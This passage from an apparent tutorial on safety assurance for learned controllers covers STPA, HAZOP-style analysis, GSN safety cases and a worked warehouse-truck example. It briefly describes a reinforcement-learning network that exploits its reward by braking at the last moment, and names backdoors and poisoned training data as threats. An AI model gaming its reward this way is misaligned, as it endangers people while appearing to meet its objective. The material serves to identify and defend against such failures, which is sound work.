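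The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of the controllers, the processes they control, the commands they send and the feedback they receive. The truck's network sends accelerations to the motor and brakes, and the sensor returns distance and speed. Above the network, a shift supervisor sends the truck into the aisle and can stop it by radio. Every controller relies on a process model, which is its representation of the process it controls. The network receives only distance and speed, so its model leaves out water on the concrete, which a human driver's model would include.

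Analysts then go through each command and look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in some context. There are four types:

- Not provided: the network does not brake although the truck is about to run out of stopping distance.
- Provided in the wrong context: the network brakes fully while a tall, loose load stands on the forks.
- Wrong timing: the network starts to brake a second late, which costs 10 m at top speed.
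- Wrong duration: the network releases the brakes before the truck has stopped.

STPA is a worst-case method. Analysts list an action as unsafe if it could lead to a hazard in some circumstances, however rare, so they do not need to estimate how often, for example, a floor is wet.

For each unsafe action, the analysts write causal scenarios that explain how it could happen. The cause can lie inside the controller, in wrong feedback, or in the plant's failure to carry out a correct command. Finally, the analysts turn their findings into design constraints. According to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), each constraint that the developers decide to enforce needs at least one controller responsible for it, such as an automatic safeguard or a human supervisor. The developers add that controller to the diagram and repeat the analysis, since the new controller can also issue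 unsafe commands.

### Have Leash: STPA for a neural network pilot

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, applied the method to a hypothetical flight test called "Have Leash". A neural network trained by reinforcement learning flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a human-piloted lead aircraft. Run time assurance, a component that corrects dangerous commands during flight, keeps the wingman from hitting the lead or leaving the test range. A separate monitor hands control to an onboard safety pilot if the aircraft leaves a restricted set of flight conditions. They wanted to find the design requirements before anyone built the system.

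The team listed five losses: death or injury, damage on the ground, damage to an aircraft, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and mission failure. It also named six hazards: an aircraft comes too close to another aircraft or the terrain, loses control, leaves its permitted airspace, manoeuvres too aggressively, fails to keep its data, or fails to carry out the planned operations. Analyses of this kind use fewer than a dozen high-level hazards, so a group of experts can discuss and dispute each one, which they could not do for every situation an aircraft might meet.

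| Product of the analysis | Number |
|---|---|
| Losses | 5 |
| Hazards, each with one safety constraint | 6 |
| Soft constraints (desirable but not enforced) | 4 |
| Common cause scenarios, collected in advance from interviews | 14 |
| Unsafe control actions in the published tables | 69 |
| Numbered requirements in the published tables | 86 |

Of the 69 unsafe control actions, 42 concern information that the lead sends to the wingman. Most of these follow a template in which an item of data, such as airspeed or remaining fuel, is wrong or missing. The other 27 arise inside the wingman, and only four of them concern the network's output. In these four, the network gives a dangerous command, gives none, gives one too early or too late, or fails to record its data.

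Five requirements address these four actions. To address dangerous commands, developers must train the network with penalties for breaking the soft constraints and flight limits, or use run time assurance during training. This requirement applies only to training and does not limit what the trained network may command. As the truck's reward showed, a finite penalty cannot rule out a rare violation. The run time assurance must therefore prevent collisions, and it must correct any command that would violate safe separation or take the aircraft out of its airspace. Sixteen requirements apply to the signal it sends.

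The most useful findings concern how the parts work together, and a review of the network alone would not have found them. A test engineer might turn the run time assurance off and back on when the aircraft is already too close to the lead, so the interface has to check for this and warn the engineer first. The system also has to check that each test starts far enough from the lead and from the edge of the range to allow a safe response. The safety pilot has to be flying whenever someone changes the boundaries of the range during a flight. The team also found that its diagram lacked several feedback signals.

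A long list also makes mistakes easier to miss. Ten of the template requirements repeat the same copying error. For example, if the lead finds a fault in its fuel reading, the printed requirement is to report an invalid orientation rate. Hobbs and colleagues describe the requirements as work in progress at an early research stage.

### Hazard contribution modes

The Have Leash tables attribute the network's dangerous commands only to training that does not consider safety constraints. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) examines the causes in more detail, starting from the learned component and working upwards. It sorts the component's dangerous outputs by whether they are accurate and whether they are expected. An output is accurate if it is close to the best one by the standard used in training, such as the correct label or the action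 with the highest reward. It is expected if it is consistent with what the developers saw when they validated the component.

| Mode | Example |
|---|---|
| Expected and accurate | A car correctly measures its distance to lane markings that roadworkers have removed but that are still visible. |
| Expected with error | Sensor errors make the lane boundary appear farther away than it is, and the car leaves its lane. |
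| Unexpected and accurate | A drone banks left to avoid an oncoming aircraft, because that maximises its reward, while the rules of the air require both to bank right. |
| Unexpected with error | A detector with good average scores misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background. |

The accurate modes are the main contribution. Conventional failure analysis covers the ways a component can fail, but the drone that banks left has done what its training rewarded. Smith and colleagues use separate thresholds for accuracy, for meeting a requirement and for safety, so they can identify outputs that meet the requirement but are unsafe.

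Developers can largely prevent the expected modes by putting known dangerous conditions into the training data, penalising them in the reward and testing for them. Handling the unexpected modes depends more on detecting them during operation and designing the system to limit the damage. Smith and colleagues illustrate the modes with examples but do not apply them to a complete system. They leave out interactions with other components and do not claim that the four modes are exhaustive.

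### Guide words

The chemical industry has used Hazard and Operability Analysis (HAZOP) since the 1970s. A team of experts divides a system into nodes, such as a pipe or a pump, and combines a guide word like "no", "less" or "late" with an attribute like "flow". Each combination describes a deviation from the design, and the team looks for its causes, its consequences and ways to prevent it. For the truck's brakes, the team would quickly identify worn brakes, heavy pallets and wet floors as causes of "less deceleration".

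In the 2022 workshop paper *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Conmy and colleagues adapt HAZOP to systems with learned components. Their method, HILLS, applies guide words at three levels: the whole system, the steps in developing the network, and the network's internal layers. They give some existing words new meanings, so that "less" refers to the amount of data instead of the volume of a liquid. They also add five words: "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "incapable" (for data that nobody can label) and "perturbed" (for data that an attacker has altered).

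The case study is an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and an image-recognition network to find a dock. At the system level, the deviation "no action" leads to an erratic path in the current. One cause is missing camera data, and one remedy is a second, sound-based guidance system. At the development level, the deviation "wrong label" occurs when people mislabel images, and it leads to poor accuracy. Deviations caused by an attacker include contaminated training data, small calculated disturbances of the input, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change the network's output.

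The analysis becomes weaker inside the network. One entry gives too few layers as a cause of wrong outputs and more layers as the remedy, which is general advice on training that is hard to trace to a collision. Qi and colleagues also connect the levels in a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes with a probability for each link, but their probabilities are only illustrative. They acknowledge that the choice of guide words is subjective. The project behind the study also uses reinforcement learning to plan the vehicle's motion, but for lack of space the paper covers only the perception network, so it does not test the method on a learned controller.

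### What each method finds and misses

The methods differ mainly in where their users look. STPA directs attention to commands, feedback and the people around the system, so it is good at finding missing signals and conflicts between safeguards. It is weaker on the inside of a trained network, and gives an analyst who has written "the network brakes too late" little help in explaining why. *RL-STPA* argues that analysts have to reinterpret the steps for learned controllers. Hazard contribution modes help explain why a network behaves dangerously, but only once the hazards are known, and they do not cover a correct command that the brakes fail to carry out. Guide words apply to development as well as operation, so they can reveal mislabelled data and tampering during training. But analysts apply them to one node at a time, so they can miss a danger like the one on the Washington ferries, which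 arises only when two sound parts interact.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with traditional methods, including HAZOP, analysts using STPA found all the scenarios that the others found and many more. In some cases only STPA revealed the cause of an accident that the analysts did not know had happened, which is a good test because hindsight could not help them. But this summary comes from the method's developers, who refer readers to workshop presentations for details. Leveson and Thomas also found STPA much less costly than the traditional methods, while *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* describes it as labour-intensive and dependent on experts. Qi and colleagues consider HAZOP easier to conduct and explain. These works do not compare the methods on the same learned controller, so for now it is sensible to use STPA for the whole system and the other two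 for the part of the diagram that contains the network.

### Four threats to the truck

The most important unsafe control action for the truck is braking that comes too late or has too little effect. Four causes follow from how the network was developed and what it can measure.

| Threat | Do the requirements cover it? | Place in the safety argument |
|---|---|---|
| T1: The floor is wet, and the brakes deliver only 2 m/s². | No | Monitored condition, with a new speed limit |
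| T2: Training has favoured braking at the last moment. | Yes, through the braking rule | Requirement on the network |
| T3: A person steps out 6 m ahead of the truck. | Only the command to give | Assumption that nobody enters the aisle |
| T4: The distance reading is 1 m too high because of tampering. | No | Monitored condition, with an assumption |

T1 is a mismatch between the simulator and the warehouse, which makes it a case of distribution shift. In one form, which Smith and colleagues call concept shift, the inputs can look familiar while the right response to them has changed. A wet floor is an example. At 14 m and 10 m/s the network receives the same two numbers whether the floor is wet or dry, so a check for unusual inputs would not detect the wet floor.

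Simulator mismatch can affect even trained pilots. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator at the University of Graz whose pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals lasted in the real aircraft. The simulator did not show the small downward pitch of the nose as an aircraft comes to a stop, so pilots braked harder and longer than necessary.

At 10 m/s on the wet floor, the truck needs 25 m to stop. The braking rule takes effect within 14.5 m of the obstacle, so the truck hits it at 6.5 m/s or more even though the network meets every requirement. The wet-runway landing at Warsaw is a real precedent. According to Thomas (2018), Airbus afterwards lowered the weight condition from 6.3 tons on each main landing gear (about 12.6 tons in total) to 2 tons.

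Assuming a dry floor, as the operating domain specifies, is not enough because roofs leak and cleaners mop. Requiring the network to brake earlier on a wet floor would not help, because the network cannot tell that the floor is wet. The remaining option is a monitored condition. At the entrance to each aisle, the truck brakes fully for half a second from 3 m/s, which should reduce its speed by 2 m/s. If the speed falls by only 1 m/s, a separate limiter holds the truck to 3 m/s. At that speed it needs 2.25 m to stop on the wet floor, and the braking rule takes effect with at least 2.6 m left. Measuring the brakes only in a real emergency would be too late. The test can miss a puddle halfway down the aisle, so the developers also have to assume that the floor is no wetter there than at the entrance, or repeat the test along the way.

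T2 is an exploited reward. The reward favours short trips and the simulator's brakes never weaken, so the highest-scoring network begins full braking with almost no distance to spare. It may never collide in the simulator. In the warehouse, if it starts to brake 12.5 m from the rack and the brakes deliver 3.8 m/s² instead of 4 m/s², the truck hits the rack at more than 2 m/s. In the terms of Smith and colleagues, this output is accurate and hazardous. The braking rule already forbids it, so T2 enters the argument as a requirement. The threat analysis also shows that a perfect record in the same simulator would not be evidence against T2.

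T3 is an unfamiliar input. States like 6 m at 9 m/s are rare in training, so nobody can predict from the data how the network will respond. The braking rule still applies there, so developers can check whether the network obeys it. Full braking would reduce the impact speed from 9 to about 5.7 m/s, but the truck needs more than 10 m to stop, so no command can prevent the collision. The argument therefore depends on the assumption that nobody enters the aisle while the truck is moving, and somebody has to be responsible for inspecting the fence and the lock.

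T4 is input tampering. Suppose someone alters the sensor's calibration so that it reads 1 m too far. With an exact sensor, the braking rule leaves at least half a metre to spare, so the error can use up the whole margin and the truck may hit the rack at up to 2 m/s. A monitor can compare successive readings, since at speed v the distance should shrink by about v/10 metres in a tenth of a second. This reveals a sudden jump but not a constant error, which leaves the differences unchanged. To find a constant error, the truck must measure its distance to a post at a known position before each trip. The developers assume that nobody touches the sensor between checks. A knocked bracket can produce the same reading as an attacker, so the monitor does not need to determine whether the change was deliberate.

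### The objection that the list of threats is incomplete too

A critic can object that this work has only replaced one incomplete list with another. If developers could not think of every requirement, there is little reason to believe they will think of every threat, and an argument that addresses each listed threat does not cover the missing ones.

An STPA analysis can miss threats. The Have Leash tables cover seven of the 17 signals inside the wingman and one of the nine sets of signals between the aircraft and the ground, and the study's diagram leaves out the pilot's displays to reduce complexity. STPA analysts search a diagram that people drew, so if the truck's diagram omits the cleaning crew, the analysts may never think of a freshly mopped floor. Leveson and Thomas write that the method ensures the analysis includes all potential causal factors in losses. Their comparisons with other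 methods cannot establish this, because finding more scenarios than another method does not show that none remain.

One reply is that a systematic search makes some gaps visible. If the truck's diagram contains three commands (the network's acceleration, and the supervisor's start and stop), the four types of unsafe action give twelve combinations, and a reviewer can ask about any that the analysts left blank. The search for causes is harder to check. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) therefore proposes a formal structure for scenarios, partly so that reviewers can assess their completeness and find gaps. This reply holds only for what the diagram includes, since a blank combination cannot reveal a controller that the analysts left out of the diagram.

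Some protections work without a complete list of causes. The truck's brake test measures deceleration, so it also responds to oil, ice, worn tyres and heavy pallets, even if no analyst thought of them. The run time assurance in Have Leash corrects a command that leads towards a collision, whatever caused the network to issue it. These protections still need a complete list of hazards, but that list is much shorter and easier to review than a list of threats. They also face threats of their own. For example, Hobbs and colleagues include scenarios in which the run time assurance receives a false position report or meets flight conditions outside its design range.

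Another reply is that lists of requirements and lists of threats tend to omit different dangers. The requirements for the truck omitted the wet floor because the people who wrote them were thinking about distances and speeds, but asking about weak brakes revealed it at once. If different people write the two lists, a danger is left out only when both groups miss it. This helps less if the same engineers write both, so the developers should give the threat analysis to people who did not write the requirements.

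These replies support the claim that the analysts examined every command in a stated diagram for all four types of unsafe action, and that a requirement, an assumption or a monitored condition addresses each threat they found. They do not show that the developers have identified all threats, so a safety case should not claim this. The possibility of a missing threat remains in the case as a defeater, a stated reason for doubt, and people have to keep adding to the list of threats after the truck enters service. For example, if the truck fails its brake test with a light load on a dry floor, none of the four threats explains the failure, and someone has to find the cause.

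## Building the argument in goal structuring notation

A safety argument that moves from "the software meets its requirements" to "the software does not endanger anyone" is valid only if the requirements are sufficient, and the node that states this condition is easy to leave out of a diagram. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical safety case as suited to systems that engineers design to precise specifications and whose hazards they can identify systematically. The truck's developers have neither a full specification nor a list of threats that they know to be complete, so their argument has to show which situations the requirements don't cover and what protects the truck in them.

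### One top claim and three branches

The five-node argument in the first section had a single line of support. Its replacement starts with these nodes:

- Goal 1: "The truck collides with something in fewer than 1 in 100,000 trips down the aisle."
- Context 1, attached to Goal 1: "Straight, level aisle, wet or dry; distance 0 to 50 m; speed 0 to 10 m/s; ordinary loads."
- Assumption 1, attached to Goal 1: "Nobody enters the aisle while the truck is moving."
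- Strategy 1, below Goal 1: "Argument over the stated requirements, the threats that the analysts found, and all remaining behaviour."
- Justification 1, attached to Strategy 1: "Nobody knows whether the requirements or the list of threats are complete."

Three goals follow below Strategy 1. Goal 2 concerns the stated requirements, Goal 3 the threats, and Goal 4 everything else.

The figure of 1 in 100,000 is invented, like the truck. It makes Goal 1 a claim that can turn out to be false, whereas "the truck is acceptably safe" has no definite meaning until a context defines "acceptably". Context 1 no longer limits the aisle to dry floors, because the threat analysis showed that floors get wet.

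Assumption 1 comes from threat T3, a person stepping out in front of the truck. All three branches depend on it because the braking rule is valid only for stationary obstacles and no monitor can prevent a collision with that person.

Every cause of a collision falls into one of the three branches, because Goal 4 covers whatever Goals 2 and 3 leave out. If the developers had divided the argument by situation instead (an empty aisle, a rack ahead, a parked truck), a critic could have asked for evidence that no situation was missing. The drawback is that Goal 4 has to hold even though nobody knows in advance what will go wrong.

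### The stated requirements

- Goal 2: "The truck does not collide while the conditions in Context 2 hold."
- Context 2: "The readings are exact, the brakes deliver 4 m/s², the obstacle stands still, and the trip starts with a margin of more than 2 m."
- Goal 2.1: "Whenever d is at most v²/8 + 2, the network commands -4 m/s²."
- Goal 2.2: "Any controller that obeys this rule stops the truck before it reaches the obstacle."
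- Goal 2.3: "The braking rule does not conflict with any other requirement."

R2, the ban on braking beyond 20 m, has no goal of its own, because a truck that violates it by braking too early does not hit anything. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, a journal article on AMLAS, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) likewise consider only requirements that affect operational safety. R2 still matters for Goal 2.3. The evidence for that goal is that the braking rule never applies beyond 14.5 m and R2 never applies within 20 m, so no situation falls under both.

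The developers can support Goal 2.2 with the calculation that at least half a metre of margin remains when braking starts. Goal 2.1 needs a proof that covers the network's whole input range. That proof is only one item of evidence. According to SRI's *assurance cases* page, formal verification establishes that one formal model is consistent with another, typically an implementation with its specification, and other parts of the case must supply the rest.

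The AMLAS verification pattern includes some of what the argument needs besides the proof. Next to the proof result, Paterson and colleagues place a goal that the formal model sufficiently represents the network and its operating environment. In their road-sign detector example, the vehicle's computer needs a lighter software library that stores the weights at lower precision, so the developers have to repeat their verification on that hardware. The truck's developers face the same problem if they prove Goal 2.1 for a network with 32-bit weights and then install a version rounded to 8 bits. They have to either add a goal that the two versions give the same commands or carry out the proof on the rounded version.

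The AMLAS pattern also includes the claim that the formal property captures the intent of the safety requirement. It includes this claim as a justification, which GSN does not require anyone to support with evidence. This is risky for a learned controller, given the semantic gap between intended and specified behaviour. Goal 2.2 removes most of the need for such a judgement. If every controller that obeys the rule stops in time, the rule is good enough under Context 2, even if it reflects the intent imperfectly.

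### The derived threats

- Goal 3: "None of the threats T1 to T4 leads to a collision."
- Goal 3.1, for a wet floor: "When the brakes deliver less than 4 m/s², the limiter holds the truck to a speed from which it can stop."
- Goal 3.2, for last-moment braking: "The network begins full braking early enough."
- Goal 3.3, for a false distance reading: "The distance reading is never more than 0.5 m too high during a trip."

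Goal 2.1 also supports Goal 3.2, so the author can draw an arrow from Goal 3.2 to Goal 2.1 without repeating the proof. GSN allows several goals to share support as long as the arrows don't form a loop. Assumption 1 deals with the person in the aisle. The two sensor checks described for T4 provide the evidence for Goal 3.3, which needs the same assumption about tampering between the checks. Its limit of 0.5 m comes from the margin the braking rule leaves.

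Writing a goal as a full sentence can expose a gap in the design. The limiter's speed of 3 m/s was right for a wet floor. On ice, where the brakes slow the truck by 1 m/s each second, the truck needs 4.5 m to stop from that speed, but the braking rule leaves it only about 2.6 m. Goal 3.1 is therefore false as it stands. The developers have to add that the truck stays out of the aisle when the brake test at the entrance lowers its speed by less than 1 m/s.

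Goal 3 covers only the four named threats, and Goal 4 covers any others.

### The remaining behaviour

- Goal 4: "If anything else goes wrong, a runtime monitor and a fallback controller stop the truck in time."
- Goal 4.1: "The monitor raises an alarm while the truck can still stop."
- Goal 4.2: "After an alarm, the fallback controller brakes fully until the truck stands still."
- Goal 4.3: "No single fault disables both the network's braking and the monitor."

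For now each sub-goal has a hollow diamond beneath it, since nobody has designed the monitor yet. This branch does not need a list of causes, because the truck can hit a standing obstacle only if at some moment it is moving with less distance ahead of it than it needs to stop. This holds whether the cause is a badly trained weight, a worn tyre or something no analyst has imagined, so the monitor has to watch for only one condition.

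This works because Goal 1 is narrow. If it also covered damage to the goods, the list of hazards would have to include a tall load toppling, which the fallback controller's full braking could cause. The warehouse needs a separate argument for the goods.

The monitor must also check something other than the requirements. Paterson and colleagues distinguish online monitoring, which compares the component's performance during use with its predefined safety requirements, from offline monitoring, in which people look for changes that make those requirements unsuitable. A truck monitor that checked only the braking rule would repeat Goal 2.1 during operation and miss the same dangers as the rule. Offline monitoring could eventually find those dangers, but too late to protect a truck that is already moving.

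### Requirements as an assumption or as a goal

So far the argument has no node for the claim that the requirements are complete and consistent. An author can add this claim as an assumption, which needs no support, or as a goal, which must be supported.

Division of labour is one reason to state the completeness of the requirements as an assumption rather than a goal. A supplier that trains the truck's network receives the braking rule from the truck's maker and may never see the warehouse, so it cannot credibly argue that the rule is right. Another reason is that nobody can prove completeness in an open operating domain. A completeness goal would either stay undeveloped or rest on evidence too weak to support it, such as the minutes of a review meeting. An assumption is better because a reader can see at once that it has no support.

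However, an assumption needs no evidence, and here it covers the part of the case that is most likely to be wrong. Rushby observed that serious airliner incidents involving conventional software came from faulty requirements, not from software that failed to meet them. In a more recent case, Paterson and colleagues used AMLAS for an AI system that supports prostate cancer diagnosis and is in clinical trials and clinical use. After deployment, hazardous conditions emerged that the designers had not identified, including a correct positive classification with an incompletely annotated map of the tissue. The team had to re-evaluate its original hazard analysis, which AMLAS assumes was done properly.

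An assumption can also carry more risk than all the goals together. Suppose someone leaves the gate to the truck's aisle open on 1 trip in 10,000, and on one in five of those trips a person steps out too close for the truck to stop. That gives one collision in 50,000 trips, twice the total that Goal 1 allows, even if the network, the limiter and the monitor all work perfectly. The developers should therefore either give Assumption 1 an owner and an inspection record, or replace it with a goal that a lock prevents the truck from moving while the gate is open.

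Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, sets a high standard for either choice. He calls an argument indefeasible if its authors have considered everything that can go wrong so thoroughly that no new information could change the assessment. If the argument simply assumes completeness, discovering one more threat refutes that assumption and leaves the top claim unsupported. In the truck's argument, a new threat does not refute Goals 2 or 3, and Goal 1 still holds if the monitor catches the effect.

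For the truck, it is better to split the statement, because some parts are easier to check than others. Consistency (Goal 2.3) and sufficiency under stated conditions (Goal 2.2) can both be checked. Formal completeness is unnecessary, because under Context 2 the truck is safe whatever the network commands in the 28% of the rectangle that the braking rule and R2 do not cover. The remaining claim is that distance, speed and the listed threats include everything that matters. Nobody can establish this, so the argument should not contain it as a goal or an assumption. The doubt is stated in Justification 1, Goal 4 limits its consequences, and reviewers can record it as a defeater, which has its own notation in GSN.

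A supplier who has to take the requirements as given can also use an away goal, which is part of GSN's extension for modular cases and refers to a goal that another module of the safety case supports. Unlike an assumption, an away goal can direct the reader to the truck maker's argument for the braking rule. Some assumptions can also be checked while the system runs. *Assumption Generation for CPS with Machine Learning Components*, where CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, proposes using assumptions about a network's behaviour as runtime monitors that guarantee the safety of the whole system. Its example is an autonomous aircraft that relies on a network for perception.

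### How published patterns treat the requirements

An argument pattern is a reusable GSN structure with placeholders for the details of a particular system. The published patterns for machine learning differ most in which part of the argument represents doubt about the requirements.

*Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, by Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, presents an early pattern from the University of York in which the safety requirements are context for the claim that the model satisfies them. The pattern marks this context with an assurance claim point, a symbol for a separate argument about why an item deserves confidence. That argument has to show that the safety requirements keep the intent of the system's requirements, are unambiguous, and are complete with respect to the system's requirements and the operating conditions. The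 pattern has five more such points, for the operating environment, the model, the development data, the test data and the verification evidence.

AMLAS, from the same group, assumes that the requirements allocated to the component are correct (A1.1), but makes it a goal further down (G2.3) to show that the more technical requirements for the model are a valid development of them. The pattern therefore covers whether a threshold for a sign detector captures "detect stop signs in time", but not whether stop signs were the right concern. Paterson and colleagues add that each context may need its own confidence argument, and leave these arguments out of the pattern to keep it clear.

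This division helps less with a learned controller. In the delivery-vehicle study, the York team skipped the translation, so G2.3 has little to cover and nearly all the doubt about the requirements falls under A1.1. According to Paterson and colleagues, defining the scope and requirements was also a significant challenge for the AI Clinician, a reinforcement learning system that recommends doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together which treatments would be unsafe and how the system's recommendations could contribute to them.

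The templates that the British consultancy Adelard wrote for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) use Claims, Arguments, Evidence instead of goal structuring notation. In this notation, a side claim states why an argument step is valid. To replace the claim that a system has a property, such as safety, with the claim that it meets a set of requirements, an author must add the side claim that the requirements are well-defined, complete and valid. Ordinary arguments leave out this condition. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that authors often omit side claims for brevity in outline cases, and warn that a real application needs them in detail. The set also has separate templates for hazard analysis and for a safety monitor, so it covers all three of the truck's branches. The structure still includes a claim that the requirements are complete,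 which Bloomfield and colleagues support by listing sources of doubt and answering them one by one.

Kaur and colleagues published a pattern for cyber-physical systems with neural networks in 2020. *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues, describes the pattern as using assume/guarantee reasoning. One argument shows that the rest of the system is safe if the network's outputs are, and a separate one shows that the network's outputs are safe. Bagheri and colleagues build on this pattern and on AMLAS for an artificial pancreas, which measures a patient's blood glucose, predicts it with a neural network and calculates an insulin dose. The branch about the dose calculation includes the assumption that the predictions are safe, and the goal that the prediction component is safe is beside it. This kind of assumption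 is harmless because the same argument supports it elsewhere.

They instead assume that experts have adequately examined the requirements of the whole controller, which is risky, as their own table shows. One requirement is that the controller infuses additional insulin while blood glucose is below a target level. Insulin lowers blood glucose, so obeying this requirement would further lower the glucose of a patient whose level was already low. Another requirement in the same table is to suspend dosing when glucose falls below a threshold, so when glucose is below both levels, no dose satisfies both requirements. "Below" is probably a slip for "above", and a consistency goal supported by even a simple check would have caught it.

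The most recent patterns concern cars that take spoken or written instructions, using a vision-language-action (VLA) model that turns camera images and language into driving actions. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes one pattern for the claim that the system rejects dangerous instructions and another for the claim that it accepts safe ones. A standard automotive hazard analysis lists only what can go wrong, so the paper adds "safe events", the expected outcomes of following a safe instruction. The second pattern guards against a car that is safe because it refuses every instruction, much as R2 guards against a truck that never leaves its starting place.

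An instruction is either dangerous in its context or not, so this division covers every possibility, but the next level does not. There, Yu and colleagues split each claim over common driving scenarios, listing nine for the example system, SimLingo, such as changing lanes and reversing. They drew these from what a vehicle normally does and do not argue that nine are enough. The procedure ends by searching the system's documents for evidence for each of the lowest goals, but it has no step for a goal that no document supports. The safety case concerns a simulator in which other vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly, and the context nodes record this properly.

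| Pattern | Adequacy of the requirements | Behaviour outside the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Picardi and colleagues | context with a separate confidence argument | monitoring, as a claim in the wider system argument |
| AMLAS | assumption for the system's requirements, goal for their translation | through-life monitoring |
| Adelard's templates | side claim that needs support | monitor template |
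| Bagheri and colleagues, after Kaur | assumed | left undeveloped with deployment |
| Yu and colleagues | hazard analysis over common scenarios | planned work on ambiguous and adversarial instructions |

Adelard's templates are the best starting point for a controller with incomplete requirements. AMLAS is more useful for the evidence in the first branch, because it specifies what developers must show about data, training and verification.

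### Structural faults

GSN forbids loops of arrows, but circular reasoning can still enter through a context or the choice of test data. Suppose the truck's developers support Goal 2.1 with tests instead of a proof, and test only states that the truck has met on its own trips. When a reviewer asks why the other states don't matter, the developers reply that the truck never reaches them because the network brakes correctly. These two claims support each other, but the diagram shows no loop because only one of them has a node.

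Reasoning of this kind becomes valid if the claims are ordered in time. The developers choose a set of states and show that the truck starts inside it. They then show that from every state in the set, the network's command leads to a state in the set, so it follows step by step that the truck never leaves. The second claim covers every state in the set, so the developers can check it without assuming that the truck stays there. The same applies to assume/guarantee arguments. If the pancreas's predictions are accurate only within a normal range of glucose, and the controller keeps glucose in that range only when the predictions are accurate, the developers must show that the predictions are accurate and glucose is in range at the start, and that each step preserves both conditions.

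An assumption can also contain the whole claim while looking like a modest technical condition. If an author assumes that "the truck always keeps enough distance to stop", it follows that the truck never hits a standing obstacle, and nothing is left to argue. A reviewer can test for this by deleting every goal and solution below the top claim and checking whether the claim still follows from what remains. Assumption 1 passes this test because the truck can still drive into a rack in an empty aisle. A context can hide the same fault, for example if it defines the operating domain as the conditions in which the controller works reliably.

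Branches that look independent may rely on the same model. Suppose the network breaks the braking rule in 1 trip in 1,000 and the monitor misses such a failure 1 time in 1,000. If the two are independent, both fail in 1 trip in a million, well within the limit in Goal 1. Now suppose that a heavy pallet reduces the braking to 3 m/s² in 1 trip in 10,000, and that the developers assumed 4 m/s² for both the braking rule and the monitor. From top speed the truck needs 16.7 m to stop. The network begins to brake at most 14.5 m from the rack, the monitor detects no fault, and the truck hits the rack at 3.6 m/s or more. If such a trip always includes an approach at top speed, the shared figure causes ten times as many collisions as Goal 1 permits.

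The brake test in Goal 3.1 removes the dependence because it measures the deceleration. With the heavy pallet, the test lowers the speed by 1.5 m/s instead of 2, and the limiter takes over. To find such dependencies, reviewers can list the numbers, sensors and simulators each branch relies on and look for entries that recur. The distance sensor will also recur unless the monitor has its own. Bloomfield and colleagues allow for this problem in their monitor template, which combines an environmental guard, a health guard and a behaviour guard, with a side claim to justify the combination.

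Evidence often supports a weaker claim than the goal above it. Picardi and colleagues warn against the common practice of using results about a model's general performance to support a claim that it meets its safety requirements. The delivery-vehicle study used an average over missions as evidence for a limit on each mission. Evidence can also support the converse of the claim that is needed. In the road-sign example, one safety requirement is to locate a stop sign to within 1.2 m. The model is required to score at least 0.90 on a measure that combines missed signs, false detections and the overlap between the predicted and true outlines. To justify this score, Paterson and colleagues propose to show that an overlap that violates the score requirement also violates the 1.2 m limit. As worded, this would establish that every detector within the limit achieves the score, but the argument must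 show that every detector that achieves the score stays within the limit.

The first section's solution, 10,000 simulated approaches, has this fault too. Suppose none of them ended in a collision. If the true collision rate is p, the chance of this is (1 - p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000. At 95% confidence, the simulations support a claim of fewer than 1 collision in about 3,300 trips, but Goal 1 requires 1 in 100,000. The developers would need about 300,000 approaches without a collision, and even those would support the goal only under the simulated conditions of a dry floor and brakes that never weaken.

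## Proving properties of the neural network by itself

Goal 2.1 of the truck's safety argument, that the network commands -4 m/s² whenever d is at most v²/8 + 2, has not yet been proved. It is an open-loop property, meaning that it constrains the network's output for a given set of inputs and leaves out the plant. Developers state such a property by choosing a set S of inputs and a set T of acceptable outputs, then claiming that N(x) lies in T for every x in S, where N is the function the network computes.

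A verifier is a program that checks such claims by searching for a counterexample, an input in S whose output lies outside T. If it finds one, the property is false, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on that input. If it shows that no counterexample exists, the property is proved. If it runs out of time, the property remains undecided.

### A proof by hand

The truck's hidden units replace a negative total with zero. This operation is called ReLU (rectified linear unit), so ReLU(z) is z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. A network small enough to verify on paper has two inputs, two ReLU units and one output:

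y = ReLU(x₁ - x₂) + ReLU(x₂ - x₁)

Let both inputs range from 0 to 1. The property to prove is that y is at most 1.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, calculates the range of each quantity in turn. The difference x₁ - x₂ lies between 0 - 1 = -1 and 1 - 0 = 1, as does x₂ - x₁. After the ReLU operation each unit lies between 0 and 1, so their sum y lies between 0 and 2. The upper bound is correct but too loose, because y = 2 would require x₁ - x₂ and x₂ - x₁ to both equal 1, which is impossible. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic treats the two units as if they were independent.

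Splitting the problem on the sign of x₁ - x₂ removes the looseness:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second unit outputs 0, so y = x₁ - x₂, which is at most 1 - 0 = 1.
- If x₁ < x₂, the first unit outputs 0, so y = x₂ - x₁, which is again at most 1.

Every pair of inputs falls under one of the two cases, so y ≤ 1 holds everywhere in S. The stronger property y ≤ 0.99 is false, and x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 is a counterexample.

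### Bound propagation, branch and bound, and constraint solving

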